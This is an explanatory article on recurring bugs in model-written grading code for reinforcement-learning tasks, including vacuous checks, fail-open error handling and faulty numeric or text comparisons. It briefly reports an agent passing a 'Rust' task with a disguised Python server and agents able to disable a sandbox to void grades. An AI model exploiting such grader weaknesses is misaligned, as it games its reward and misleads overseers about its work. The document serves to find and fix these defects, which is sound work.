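# Characteristic defects in grading code written by language models

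## What is grading code, and why do language models write it?

Grading code is the part of an AI training task that determines whether an agent did what the task asked. An agent here is a language model that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files or clicking through an application. When the agent stops, a program called the grader inspects its submission, which may be an answer, a code patch or the final state of a whole machine. The grader returns a score or a pass/fail verdict, and training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Papers also call the grader a verifier, an evaluator or a reward function.

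Programmers write many graders by hand. Language models now write large numbers of them too, usually along with the rest of the task, and certain bugs recur in the graders they write.

### The parts of a task

In a simple example of a task, an agent receives a file of a company's 1,000 orders from 2025 and the instruction "Add up the orders in data/orders.csv by month and write the 12 totals to output/totals.json." The finished file should list the twelve months with a total for each, in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.

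Besides the instruction, the task needs a starting state, which is the files, programs and data that exist before the agent begins. In this example, the starting state is little more than the file of orders. The agent works in a workspace, usually a container, which is an isolated miniature computer that the training system can create anew for every attempt. The grader runs at the end. Most tasks also come with a reference solution (or gold, or oracle solution), which is correct or which the task's author assumes is correct. The agent is not supposed to see it. It is mainly used to test the task itself. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, which presents a collection of about 365,000 open agent tasks, describes the usual test for coding tasks. The grader must accept the reference solution and reject a null submission, which is the result of doing nothing. The company reports that "a surprising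 fraction" of open task data fails this test.

Harbor's *Overview* documents a task format, used by several of the projects below, in which the parts of a task are files in a folder. A text file holds the instruction, and separate subfolders hold a recipe for building the container, the reference solution, and a test script. The test script must write a number to a reward file, but the format does not constrain how the script produces that number.

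The field uses its terms loosely. "Environment" usually means the workspace and the actions the agent can take, but Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, found the line between environment and task "somewhat fuzzy". A simulated spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

Automatic grading is attractive because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant may repeat and the second day's food budget depends on the price of the hotel. Finding such an itinerary means searching a very large number of combinations, but a short Python function can check one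 with some lookups and comparisons.

### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more probable. The grader's output can be used directly as the reward. Hugging Face's *Harbor Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* documents a training library that does this, running the grader once after each attempt.

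A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts at one task with each other. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, write its central quantity, the advantage of an attempt, as

advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a model attempts the monthly-totals task eight times and the grader returns 1 for two attempts and 0 for six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each accepted attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each refused one about −0.58, and the update pushes the model towards the first kind and away from the second. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, uses the same comparison without the division.

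If all eight attempts receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least once in, say, 64 or 128 attempts.

The formula uses only the grader's numbers, so an attempt that the grader accepts by mistake gets the same +1.73 that an honest solution would have gotten in its place.

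### Why hand-written graders do not scale

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) say in *CUA-GYM* that hand-writing one task (an instruction, a starting state and a grader) for agents that operate desktop and web applications through the screen takes "hours of expert effort". Each new application also needs its own setup procedures and ways of inspecting the result. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. At those prices, the 32,112 tasks that Wang and colleagues synthesized would have cost between $6.4 million and $64 million. These prices cover the whole task, not only the grader, so this is a rough guide at best.

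Money may not be the main constraint. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but that managing them and controlling quality is hard. A researcher at a newer laboratory wondered how a buyer could ensure that contractors were not "just using LLMs", so the label "hand-written" deserves some suspicion.

Expert review is slow too, and it misses defects. SWE-bench, a benchmark in which the agent must fix real bugs from open-source projects, takes its tests from the projects' own developers. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 software developers screened 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The screening discarded 68.3% of the tasks in all, and the benchmark's curators drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder. A year later, 26 of those 500 turned out to have tests that accepted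 wrong patches.

Some training runs skip the code and ask a language model to judge each submission directly. But a judge costs money at every attempt, and Wang and colleagues argue that noise in its scores destabilises training. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) describes a pipeline for tasks that mix screen, tool and command-line work. The pipeline uses an agent as judge only while building tasks, to find graders that need revision. In training, the model-written code alone supplies the reward.

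So language models write the graders. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists about fifty systems that build environments as code, and for most of them it names the language model used, a version of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen or DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes training a model to construct better tasks, with difficulty and correctness as the reward, but says the ability "remains far from perfect". Raw output can be poor. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), a study of synthetic websites, only 48.6% of the tasks in unrepaired model-generated environments could be completed within a set number of steps.

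The shift is partial, and authorship is often mixed. Of the roughly 85,000 agent tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, 4,417 had a fully synthetic environment and Python checks written by an agent, while the 24,667 coding tasks relied on tests from real GitHub projects. Even when tests come from existing projects, model-written code may turn their results into the reward. For its bug-fixing tasks, the GLM-5 team had a language model write the functions that read the test output and determine which tests passed. A bug in those functions can make the grade wrong even if the tests are good.

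### One pipeline in outline

Environment synthesis means automatically producing training tasks, each with its own instruction, starting state and grader. Wang and colleagues' pipeline is a good example because it separates the jobs clearly.

The process begins with a map of what an application can do. For the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, this is a tree with 147 end points, such as conditional formatting or date formats. A sampler picks from the tree and from a grid of difficulty levels, subject areas and scenarios. A model then writes an instruction and lists the files and application states that the task assumes.

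A coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, then starts two virtual machines and two further agents. The Generator writes one script that puts the first machine into the starting state and another that puts the second machine into the state it should be in once the task is complete, which serves as the reference solution. The Discriminator writes the grader by breaking the instruction into smaller criteria and combining them into a score between 0 and 1. It may query the state of both machines but cannot open the Generator's scripts. Wang and colleagues added this restriction because an agent that writes both the scripts and the grader tends to produce a grader that re-checks the construction steps instead of checking whether the task is complete.

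The Orchestrator runs the grader on both machines, and the agents revise their scripts for up to five rounds, until the grader can distinguish the finished state from the unfinished one and other conditions are met. A panel of language models then votes on each surviving task, and a strong model attempts it. This leaves 32,112 tasks across 16 desktop applications and 94 imitation web applications.

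Other pipelines have no such barrier. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) has one model rewrite the instruction, files, reference solution, tests and container together, and keeps the task if the reference solution gets full marks. The DeepSeek-V3.2 agent proposes a task, a solution and a checking function. If the solution fails the check, the agent may change either the solution or the function until they match. When the same model writes both, a match is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because both can contain the same misreading of the task.

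However the work is divided, whoever writes a grader cannot find mistakes by running tests, as programmers do with ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues point out that these tests are missing because the submissions the grader will judge do not exist yet. The writer must also guess at requirements that the instruction leaves out. In their example, an agent handling a refund must ask the customer for confirmation first and report back afterwards, and both duties come from company policy, not from the task text.

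### False passes and false rejections

A grader can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a wrong submission that the grader accepts; a false rejection is a correct submission that it refuses. (Most papers write "false positive" and "false negative".) A grader prone to the first error is lenient, and one prone to the second is over-strict. Suppose a grader judges 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are correct:

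| | Grader accepts | Grader refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submission (100) | 80, rightly | 20 false rejections |
| Wrong submission (900) | 90 false passes | 810, rightly |

The false-pass rate is the fraction of wrong submissions that the grader accepts, here 90/900, or 10%. The false-rejection rate is the fraction of correct submissions that it rejects, here 20/100, or 20%. Gupta and Joshi combine the two as J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-rejection rate, which is 0.7 for this grader. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that accepts everything or rejects everything has a J of 0.

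Neither rate gives the share of accepted submissions that are wrong. The grader in the table accepted 170 submissions, and 90 of them, more than half, should have failed. Harder tasks have fewer correct submissions, so a false-pass rate that seems tolerable can still mean that a large share of the accepted submissions are wrong.

Published figures also measure different things. The SWE-bench Verified figure, 26 of 500 tasks, is the share of tasks with a faulty grader, which can differ greatly from the share of submissions that a grader misjudged. A grader may also be good at rejecting wrong answers but bad at accepting correct ones, or the reverse. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker, of unstated authorship, that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging the same set accepted 33.6% of wrong answers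 and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

All of this assumes a standard of correctness outside the grader, which someone has to choose. Wang and colleagues' graders check only the final state, so they give the same verdict to a clean edit and to a destructive series of steps that happens to end in the same state. Whether the second is a false pass depends on what the person who set the task wanted.

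### A grader with several defects

The grader below is for the monthly-totals task. It is an invention for purposes of illustration, not a specimen from a dataset.

```python
import json

def grade(workspace):
    success = True
    try:
        result = json.load(open(f"{workspace}/output/totals.json"))
        assert isinstance(result, dict)
        assert len(result) == 12 or result is not None
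        # months look like "2025-01"
        expected = json.load(open(f"{workspace}/data/expected.json"))
        for month in result:
            if abs(result[month] - expected.get(month, 0)) > 0.01:
                success = False
    except Exception:
        pass
    return success
```

In Python, `assert` raises an error if the statement after it is false. The `except` clause runs if anything in the `try` block above it raises an error, and `pass` does nothing. A `dict`, or dictionary, is a table of names and values, in this case months and totals. The call `expected.get(month, 0)` looks up a month in the table of expected totals and returns 0 if the month is not there.

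The code has several defects, which later sections discuss in turn. It looks reasonable at a glance because it opens the right file, checks the file's shape and compares the totals to the cent.

Gupta and Joshi sort grader errors by where they enter training: a wrong reference answer, the extraction of the answer from the submission, the checker itself, or access that lets the model tamper with the checker. For reviewing a single grader, four questions are more useful. What does the grader look at, and would its checks give different results if the agent had done nothing? How does it compare what it finds with the right answer? What does it trust, given that the agent may have been able to read or change the same files? Which correct solutions does it wrongly reject?

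## Which checks pass without examining the work?

A check is vacuous if its result does not depend on whether the agent did the task. In a log, its "passed" looks the same as any other check's. The monthly-totals grader has three faults of this kind, which together give full marks to an agent that never creates the file. Programmers wrote most of these bugs into test suites long before language models wrote any code, and testers and hardware engineers have names for some of them.

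### Checks of form and existence

A check of form looks at the format, type or interface of a submission and goes no further:

```python
result = json.load(open("output/totals.json"))
assert isinstance(result, dict)
assert all(isinstance(total, float) for total in result.values())
```

A check of the format alone will pass twelve invented numbers. Format checks are worth having, because a later comparison may crash if it gets a list instead of a table, but they are not enough on their own. They are also the easiest checks to write, since the instruction gives the format, while the right totals take work to compute. Adding a comparison with the right answer fixes the defect. If nobody knows the right answer, the grader can run the submission on an input whose answer it can work out.

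Zhang and colleagues describe a model-written grader that lacked that second step. It comes from TB-Science, a set of scientific tasks for agents that work on the command line. Twelve sensors sit in a ring on a plate and send ultrasonic waves to one another along 132 paths. The agent receives recordings from a healthy plate and must write a function, `predict`, that takes a set of recordings and returns the location of the damage. The official test runs the function on seven hidden recordings of damaged plates and allows an error of 2 cm. The starting state contains a placeholder `predict` that always returns the center of the plate.

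The agent program OpenCode, running the model GLM-5.2, wrote a grader for this task. The grader checked that the file could be parsed, imported only permitted libraries and defined `predict`, and that `predict` returned one coordinate inside the plate within 120 seconds. But it called the function only on recordings of the healthy plate, which has no damage to find, so it could not check whether the coordinate was right. The placeholder passed, so an agent could pass by doing nothing. Two other agent programs, Terminus 2 and Gemini CLI, running the same model, wrote graders that also accepted the placeholder.

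Veritas, the grader-writing system that Zhang and colleagues built, is OpenCode with extra instructions. Its grader for the task simulated damage at a point it chose on the plate, so it did not need the hidden recordings. It added a delayed copy of the signal to every path that passed within 2 cm of that point and required `predict` to find the point to within 3 cm. It ran this test at three points, each 5.7 cm from the center, and the placeholder failed at the first.

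The first grader went into use even though the experiment gives every new grader a trial run. If a grader crashes or accepts a submission known to be wrong, its author can rewrite it once. The experiment uses the rewrite only if it passes the trial, and otherwise uses the original.

No such trick is available in another of their tasks, where the agent must predict which positions in six protein sequences carry an unnamed feature, because the grader's author cannot compute the answer from the task's data. The grader that Veritas wrote with the model Qwen3.7-Plus therefore checks the format and requires every predicted position to hold a cysteine, the amino acid that carries the feature in all the training examples. It agreed with the official verdict on all seven test submissions, but the six wrong ones all had a missing or damaged answer file. A correctly formatted list of the wrong cysteines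 would have passed. This check was probably still better than guessing the answer, since the graders that guessed rejected the correct solution. Veritas instructs the grader's author to declare such a requirement unchecked, so that nobody mistakes a pass for a correct prediction.

A grader that checks a program's text without running it is also checking form. The benchmark Agents' Last Exam has a separate grader program for each task, and Zhang and colleagues do not say who wrote these programs. The grader for a survival-analysis task searches the agent's script for five text patterns and never runs it. It accepted a solution in which random numbers had replaced the survival times.

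Credit for a file's existence is weaker still:

```python
score = 0.0
if os.path.exists("output/totals.json"):
    score += 0.3
```

An empty file earns 0.3. In the damaged-plate task, where the placeholder file was there from the start, a line like this would give 0.3 for no action. Even this small partial credit can do harm, because the advantage formula from the previous section removes the difference between a small reward and a large one. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight creates an empty file and the other seven create nothing. The mean reward is 0.0375 and the standard deviation is about 0.099, so the empty file receives an advantage of about +2.65. A perfect solution in its place would receive the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. (Without that division, as in GLM-5's version, the empty file would receive 30% of the perfect solution's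 advantage.) The fix is to require the file for any credit, but award the credit for its contents.

### Conditions that cannot fail

The monthly-totals grader contains this line:

```python
assert len(result) == 12 or result is not None
```

The line before it has already established that `result` is a dictionary, and a dictionary is never `None`. The right half is therefore always true, and `or` needs only one true half, so the number of months never matters. The author may have wanted `and`. Three relatives:

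```python
if status == "done" or "complete":     # always true
    score = 1
assert (total == 500, "wrong total")   # always true
assert len(rows) >= 0                  # always true
```

Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the first condition holds whatever the status is. In the second, the parentheses turn the condition and its error message into a pair, which Python always treats as true. Python also prints a warning, but an automated pipeline may well discard it. The third holds because no list has a negative length. Writing `status in ("done", "complete")` fixes the first, removing the parentheses fixes the second, and checking for the number of rows that the task requires fixes the third.

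Tautologies can also stretch over many lines, which makes them harder to spot. A grader may compute the "expected" total from the agent's own output file, so the comparison reliably passes. A software test may replace the function it should examine with a stand-in and then check what the stand-in returns. In both cases, the fix is to take the expected value from a source outside the submission.

Loops can be vacuous too. This is the central loop of the monthly-totals grader:

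```python
for month in result:
    if abs(result[month] - expected.get(month, 0)) > 0.01:
        success = False
```

The grader's loop runs over the months that the agent wrote, so a file containing only January gets one comparison instead of twelve. An empty table, `{}`, gets none and passes. Python's `all(...)` also returns true for an empty collection, following the convention in logic that "every member of S has property P" is true when S has no members. The fix is to confirm that the submission has exactly the expected months and then loop over those.

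The Qwen3.7-Plus grader for the protein task appears to have this weakness. It loops over the positions in each prediction, so it has nothing to check when a prediction is empty. A second Veritas grader for the same task, written with Gemini 3.5 Flash, also requires at least one list to be non-empty.

### Vacuity in model checking

Hardware engineers ran into the empty-loop problem in model checking, a method in which a program explores every state that a design can reach and reports whether a formal requirement holds in all of them. A typical requirement is that every request eventually receives a grant:

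G(request → F grant)

Here G means "always" and F means "eventually". If a design mistake prevents any request from arriving, the requirement still holds, because it applies only when a request arrives. The checker therefore reports success on a broken circuit. Engineers say that such a requirement holds vacuously.

The idea has an exact definition. A design satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula could be replaced by any other formula and the whole would still hold. For the request example it is enough to try the hardest replacement, which is "false":

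G(request → false)

This second property holds only if no request ever arrives. If the checker finds that it holds too, the part about grants did not affect the first result.

The same substitution works on a grader. Suppose the comparison inside the monthly-totals loop is replaced with one that always fails, and the grader is run again on the same submission. A file with twelve correct months now fails instead of passing, so the comparison affected its verdict. `{}` still passes. A loop that works properly on the reference solution may therefore check nothing in another submission. Zhang and colleagues use a similar test on official graders for two benchmarks. They delete one check and require that at least one of their prepared submissions expose the deletion.

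### Assertions that never run

An assertion can be correct and still have no effect, because the program never reaches it:

```python
if os.path.exists("output/totals.json"):
    check_totals("output/totals.json")
print("all checks passed")
```

The author presumably added the first line to avoid a crash when the file is missing, but this skips the check in the case where it should fail. An early `return` has the same effect, and so does a misnamed test. By default, the Python test runner pytest runs only functions whose names begin with `test` and silently skips the others. Adding an `else` branch that fails would fix the code above. A more general fix is to count the checks that ran and pass a submission only if the count is right.

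Software testers call a passing test whose assertions never execute a "rotten green test", because test tools mark a pass in green. *RTj* (2019) presents a tool that looks for these tests in Java projects. It found 427, all written before coding agents. In 253 of them, the assertions sat in a branch that the program did not take. One of these, in the data-processing system Apache Flink, keeps its assertions inside an `if` whose condition is always false. Another 48 tests returned before reaching their assertions. A further 110 were "fully rotten", a category that includes a test from Alibaba's Sentinel project whose assertion never executes because a list is always empty.

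These tests had survived in maintained projects that people read and changed. Nobody had a reason to look at them, since they never failed. A grader for a single training task gets less attention, and often the only check on it is whether it accepts the reference solution. A grader whose assertions never run will pass that check.

### Errors that count as success

The most damaging line in the monthly-totals grader is `except Exception`. A failed assertion raises `AssertionError`, a subclass of `Exception`, so this line catches it. The program then reaches `return success` with `success` still set to its initial value of true. As a result, neither assertion can make the grader return false, even the one that looked sound.

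| Submission | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No file | `open` raises an error, which the handler discards | pass |
| A list instead of a table | The first assertion fails, and the handler discards the failure | pass |
| An empty table | The loop makes no comparisons | pass |
| January only, correct | The loop makes one comparison | pass |
| Totals as text, such as "1234.50" | The subtraction raises an error, which the handler discards | pass |
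| Twelve months, March wrong | The loop makes twelve comparisons, and one fails | fail |
| Twelve months, all correct | The loop makes twelve comparisons | pass |

The grader fails a submission only if it finds a wrong number before anything raises an error. An agent that does no work therefore gets full marks, even though one that adds up a year of orders and makes a single mistake gets zero. If the grader's answer file is missing or corrupt, every submission passes.

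Programmers call code that permits something when it breaks "fail-open", and code that refuses "fail-closed". The usual fix for a fail-open grader is to make failure the default and return success in only one place, after the last check. Exception handlers should also catch only the errors their author foresaw. Wang and colleagues' pipeline has rules that forbid certain fail-open patterns. Ordinary `if` statements are also safer than `assert` for verdicts, because Python skips every `assert` when run with the optimization flag.

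Shell scripts, which often launch the tests and record the reward, can fail open with no handler in sight:

```bash
pytest tests/ | tee log.txt
if [ $? -eq 0 ]; then echo 1 > reward.txt; fi
```

The first line runs the tests and sends their output through `tee`, a program that saves a copy. The second line checks whether that command succeeded, but by default the shell reports only the result of the last program in the chain. That program is `tee`, which succeeds whenever it can write the log, so every submission gets a 1, even if all its tests fail. Adding `set -o pipefail` fixes this.

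Whole safeguards can also fail open. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe training groups of agents in 147 environments, some of which require building a working system from scratch in a given programming language. One task was to build a version of the database Redis in Rust. The grader, whose author they do not name, should have run each submission inside a jail, a restricted space from which a program can reach few files and no other programs. But the jail software could not start under the surrounding container's permissions, so the grader silently ran the submission without the jail, as the most privileged user and with access to the whole file system. The team found out when they discovered that a "Rust" server was a few lines of Rust that started a Python server.

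They fixed this by no longer depending on the jail. They now check the source and the build before anything runs. The finished program may not contain the system calls that start other programs, and the image may not contain a Python interpreter under any name. The jail remains as a second line of defense. If the fallback had stopped with an error, it would have revealed the problem on the first day, though Zarov and colleagues point out that stopping with an error has its own drawback, discussed below.

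### Grading the reference solution by mistake

A grader can also run every check properly on the wrong code. In *LEGO-RL*, a framework for training coding agents, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list six ways in which rewards failed to reflect the agent's work. One is a grader that applies the reference patch itself. The tests then run on the correct solution, so the attempt passes whatever the agent did, at least when its edits do not conflict with the patch.

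They put the incidence at 2.5%. Their table gives no unit, but the figure is probably a share of tasks, because the remedy was to remove the affected tasks from the pool. They also do not say who wrote the graders or how the patch got in. Tasks are usually tested with their reference solutions, and a script that applies the patch for that test could plausibly have been reused, unchanged, for grading.

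This defect is in the setup, perhaps in a single line. Every test may be excellent, so reading the tests would not reveal it. The quickest way to find it is to grade a null submission, in this case an untouched copy of the repository.

A grader that accepts everything wastes computing time in training but teaches the model nothing wrong, because equal scores produce no update. The monthly-totals grader is worse because it is only partly vacuous, so it scores some attempts higher than others, and the higher scores go to the wrong ones.

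### Errors that count as failure

Returning false on any error stops a grader from failing open, but it also records faults in the grading system as genuine zeros. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts are correct and each should receive an advantage of +1.73. If the grading container runs out of memory on one of the two and the grader returns 0, that attempt receives about −0.38 and the other's advantage rises to about +2.65. The update then pushes the model away from one correct solution and too strongly towards the other.

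Zarov and colleagues argue that false zeros correlate with what the agent did, so they bias the learning as well as adding noise, and do not cancel out over a long run. For example, a submission that starts a large program is more likely to exceed a memory limit than one that prints a constant. Session-killing failures, such as memory limits and stalled servers, led the team to make fixes in 49 environment repositories. An attempt that visibly crashes can be retried or dropped, but a false zero that arrives as an ordinary grade looks like any other zero.

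Du and colleagues add a third outcome for attempts that fail because of the infrastructure. Each attempt carries a weight of 1 or 0, and these attempts get weight 0, which removes them from the update. An attempt that the model did not finish keeps its weight. Likewise, if a repository does not build, the system must report a setup failure instead of a score of zero. Such failures can be rare. In one of their training runs, environment or grader failures made up 0.4% of attempts on a 500-task validation set, both at the start and at the end.

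However, dropping attempts that end in an error lets an agent avoid a bad score by causing an error. Zarov and colleagues considered making the jail compulsory, so that grading would stop with an error whenever the jail failed. They rejected the idea because agents in their environments have wide powers over the container and could disable the jail to turn every grade into an error. They chose to grade the attempt anyway and note the failed jail in the result's metadata. This fail-open design seems defensible only because the build checks now serve the jail's purpose and because somebody reads the metadata.

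A version of the monthly-totals grader without the vacuous checks has to make the same distinction:

```python
import json

def grade(workspace):
    # An error in this part is the grader's own: record no score.
    expected = json.load(open(f"{workspace}/data/expected.json"))
    if len(expected) != 12:
        raise RuntimeError("the answer file is incomplete")

    try:
        result = json.load(open(f"{workspace}/output/totals.json"))
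    except (OSError, ValueError):
        return False          # missing or unreadable submission

    if not isinstance(result, dict) or set(result) != set(expected):
        return False          # wrong shape or wrong months
    for month, total in expected.items():
        if not isinstance(result[month], (int, float)):
            return False
        if abs(result[month] - total) > 0.01:
            return False
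    return True               # only after twelve comparisons
```

The function can now return true, return false, or raise an error that leaves the attempt without a score. The repair works only if the program that calls the function leaves those attempts unscored. Only the vacuous checks have changed. The comparison is the same as before, and the answer file is still in the agent's workspace.

Even here, it isn't always clear whether the agent or the grader caused an error. `OSError` covers both a missing file, which is the agent's fault, and a failing disk, which isn't. If the distinction matters, the system can grade the reference solution in a fresh container immediately after an error. If that also fails, the problem is probably in the grading system.

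### How often do models write such checks?

The closest evidence comes from tests that coding agents write for ordinary software, which resemble graders but serve a different purpose. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined the test files in 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five coding agents. They searched the added lines for assertions and sorted each file's changes into eight categories. Changes counted as weak if they contained no assertion, or only checks such as "this value exists" or "this is true". They counted as strong if they compared a value with an expected one, or checked for a particular error, type or content. By this measure, 80.2% of 86,156 sets of changes were weak.

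That figure overstates the problem, because renaming a variable in a well-tested file counts as weak when it adds no assertion. Newly created files are a fairer sample because they have no earlier content, and there the strong share ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. With differences that large, "models" is not a very useful category here. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Codex supplied 65% of them, so the overall number mostly describes one agent, which has since had several successors.

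*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) counted assertions instead of files and found much better results. It rated 85.4% of the assertions in agents' Python tests as strong, against 88.1% in tests by people. Its standard is generous, since `assertTrue` counts as strong if it contains any function call. More importantly, a file without assertions adds nothing to either percentage, so the two results are compatible. When agents write an assertion, it usually checks something, but many of their files may not contain one.

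Agents may write print statements instead of assertions. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that agents' test files contained more statements that display values than assertions that check them. Depending on the model, 15% to 20% of the assertions were sanity checks, such as whether a value is not empty or has the right type. Printing is useful to an agent that will read the output and decide what to do next, but nobody reads what a grader prints.

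The best-controlled comparison points the other way. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) examined 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects, comparing work done with and without agents within the same project. Tests added with an agent's help were more likely to check an outcome, with an odds ratio of 1.71. If 80% of the tests people add alone check an outcome, about 87% of those added with an agent would. The data are also more recent, running to April 2026. But developers worked on these changes with the agent and then merged them, while an unattended pipeline produces thousands of graders without a developer's involvement.

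The one direct comparison of exception handlers is in *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which ran a scanner for code that hides its own failures over 955 files attributed to AI and 955 files by people, matched for language and size. The scanner found 263 cases of overly broad or silent exception handling in the files attributed to AI, about 42% more than the 185 in the files by people. The two sets were about equal on several other checks, and people did worse at supervising background tasks. Parris built the scanner and chose what it looks for, and the files are ordinary code, not graders. Some of the cases it counted may also be deliberate and harmless.

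Parris suggests that the habit comes from training on human feedback, because raters notice a crash immediately but may miss a wrong result that raises no error. No experiment in the paper tests this, and Parris leaves a comparison of models before and after such training to future work. Parris's example is a function that saves data and returns `{"status": "ok"}` whether or not the save succeeded. In a web service, such a function occasionally loses a record, but a grader with the same structure gives out rewards even when its checks fail.

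These studies are less independent than they look, since Banik and colleagues, Jhanglani and colleagues and Parris all drew their agent-written code from the same public collection of pull requests. None of them measures how many graders pass work without examining it. At most, they suggest that some models, left alone, often write test files that check little, and that the rate depends heavily on the model.

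Asking an agent to review its tests may not help much either. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues (2026) in which Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode had to update tests after a code change. The agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and did not check the new behavior, because they worked by running the tests and responding to failures.

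## How does the comparison with the right answer go wrong?

The repaired monthly-totals grader makes all twelve comparisons, but it would still accept a file with no correct totals. Even when a grader has access to both the submission and the right answer, it can compare them incorrectly. Most of the known examples come from published benchmarks and software libraries, and studies of them rarely report whether a person or a model wrote the grading code.

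### Numbers

The special value NaN, short for "not a number", marks a numerical result that is missing or undefined. Any test of whether NaN is greater than, less than or equal to something comes out false. The monthly-totals grader refuses a total only if this test is true:

```python
if abs(result[month] - total) > 0.01:
    return False
```

If the agent's total is NaN, the difference is NaN too, the test is false, and the grader moves on to the next month. The type check before it doesn't help, because Python counts NaN as a number. This can happen without any cheating. One missing price in the orders file can turn a whole sum into NaN, and Python's JSON functions write and read NaN by default, although the JSON standard forbids it. The fix is to state what must be true for a pass:

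```python
if not abs(result[month] - total) <= 0.01:
    return False
```

The data-analysis library pandas causes the opposite problem, since by default it skips NaN when it computes an average or a maximum. If a grader uses pandas to find the largest error in a column, a submission with one correct number and 999 blanks has an error of zero.

The 0.01 in the monthly-totals grader is an absolute tolerance. Many graders use a relative one and accept an answer *a* in place of the right answer *b* if

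|a − b| ≤ r × |b|

A relative tolerance suits measurements but not counts, so whole-number answers should have to match exactly. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four checkers of mathematical answers. One of them compares two answers first as text, then as numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.0001, and finally as algebraic expressions. When answers were off by one, it rejected all 1,081 whose correct value was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 whose correct value was 10,000 or more, because one ten-thousandth of 10,000 is 1. Its overall false-pass rate on these answers, 16.0%, does not reveal this sharp threshold. The other three checkers did not make this mistake. The default settings of `isclose`, a comparison function in the numerical library NumPy, put the threshold at 100,000.

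Even a correctly applied tolerance may be the wrong size. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit that shifted numerical results by various multiples of the tolerance. The grader accepted every shift up to 0.99 times the tolerance and rejected every shift of 1.01 times or more, so it applied the tolerance correctly. But the audit also included 800 submissions labeled as incorrect, and three of them passed. Two were circuit results that differed from the correct output by a single unit, which was within the tolerance. Either the tolerance was too loose or the labels were too strict, and deciding which requires knowing how precise the circuit has to be.

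### Mathematical expressions

A grader that compares text will reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", so graders for mathematics try to determine whether two expressions are equal. No algorithm can do this in every case if the expressions may contain functions such as sine and absolute value. A common shortcut is to evaluate both expressions at a few points, but this can treat different expressions as equal, since x and |x| agree at every positive number and sin(πx) equals 0 at every whole number. The test points should therefore include negative numbers and fractions.

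In practice, the errors usually have more ordinary causes. Xin took 4,990 right answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, for example by adding a period at the end. The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two of them used the same library, math-verify, with different settings, and disagreed about half of the rewrites. With the library's default settings, spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the false rejections. The checker with the relative tolerance never rejected a rewrite, but it crashed or gave no verdict on 12.7% of them, and a carelessly written training system would record these failures as zeros.

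False passes are less common in this area. Gupta and Joshi report that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, it is correct at least 99% of the time. Mathematical answers are short and have a fixed meaning, but graders for agent tasks often have to handle longer, looser text.

### Words and patterns

The simplest way to grade a written reply is to search it for the right answer:

```python
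if "12" in reply:
    score = 1
```

A grader that only checks whether the reply contains "12" accepts "112", "it is certainly not 12", and a list of every number from 1 to 100. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) warns about negation, answers that are easy to guess, and replies that list every possibility. It reports the last problem in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. Part of the τ-bench grader checks whether the agent's messages contain certain required text, so an agent could pass that check by returning all the data. The paper also reports that various faults in text matching inflated agents' measured performance by 5.2% in WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks. Asking for the answer in a separate field and comparing the whole field prevents most of these errors.

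*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) used fuzzing, or testing a program with many generated inputs, to measure how much such a repair can achieve. A deliberately faulty grader, which accepted a response if the right number appeared anywhere in the text, passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. Ray designed both the fault and the responses, so these numbers do not show how common the fault is. In a separate test, though, math-verify accepted all ten responses that mentioned the right number without presenting it as the final answer. Whether those are false passes depends on whether the instruction asked for a marked answer.

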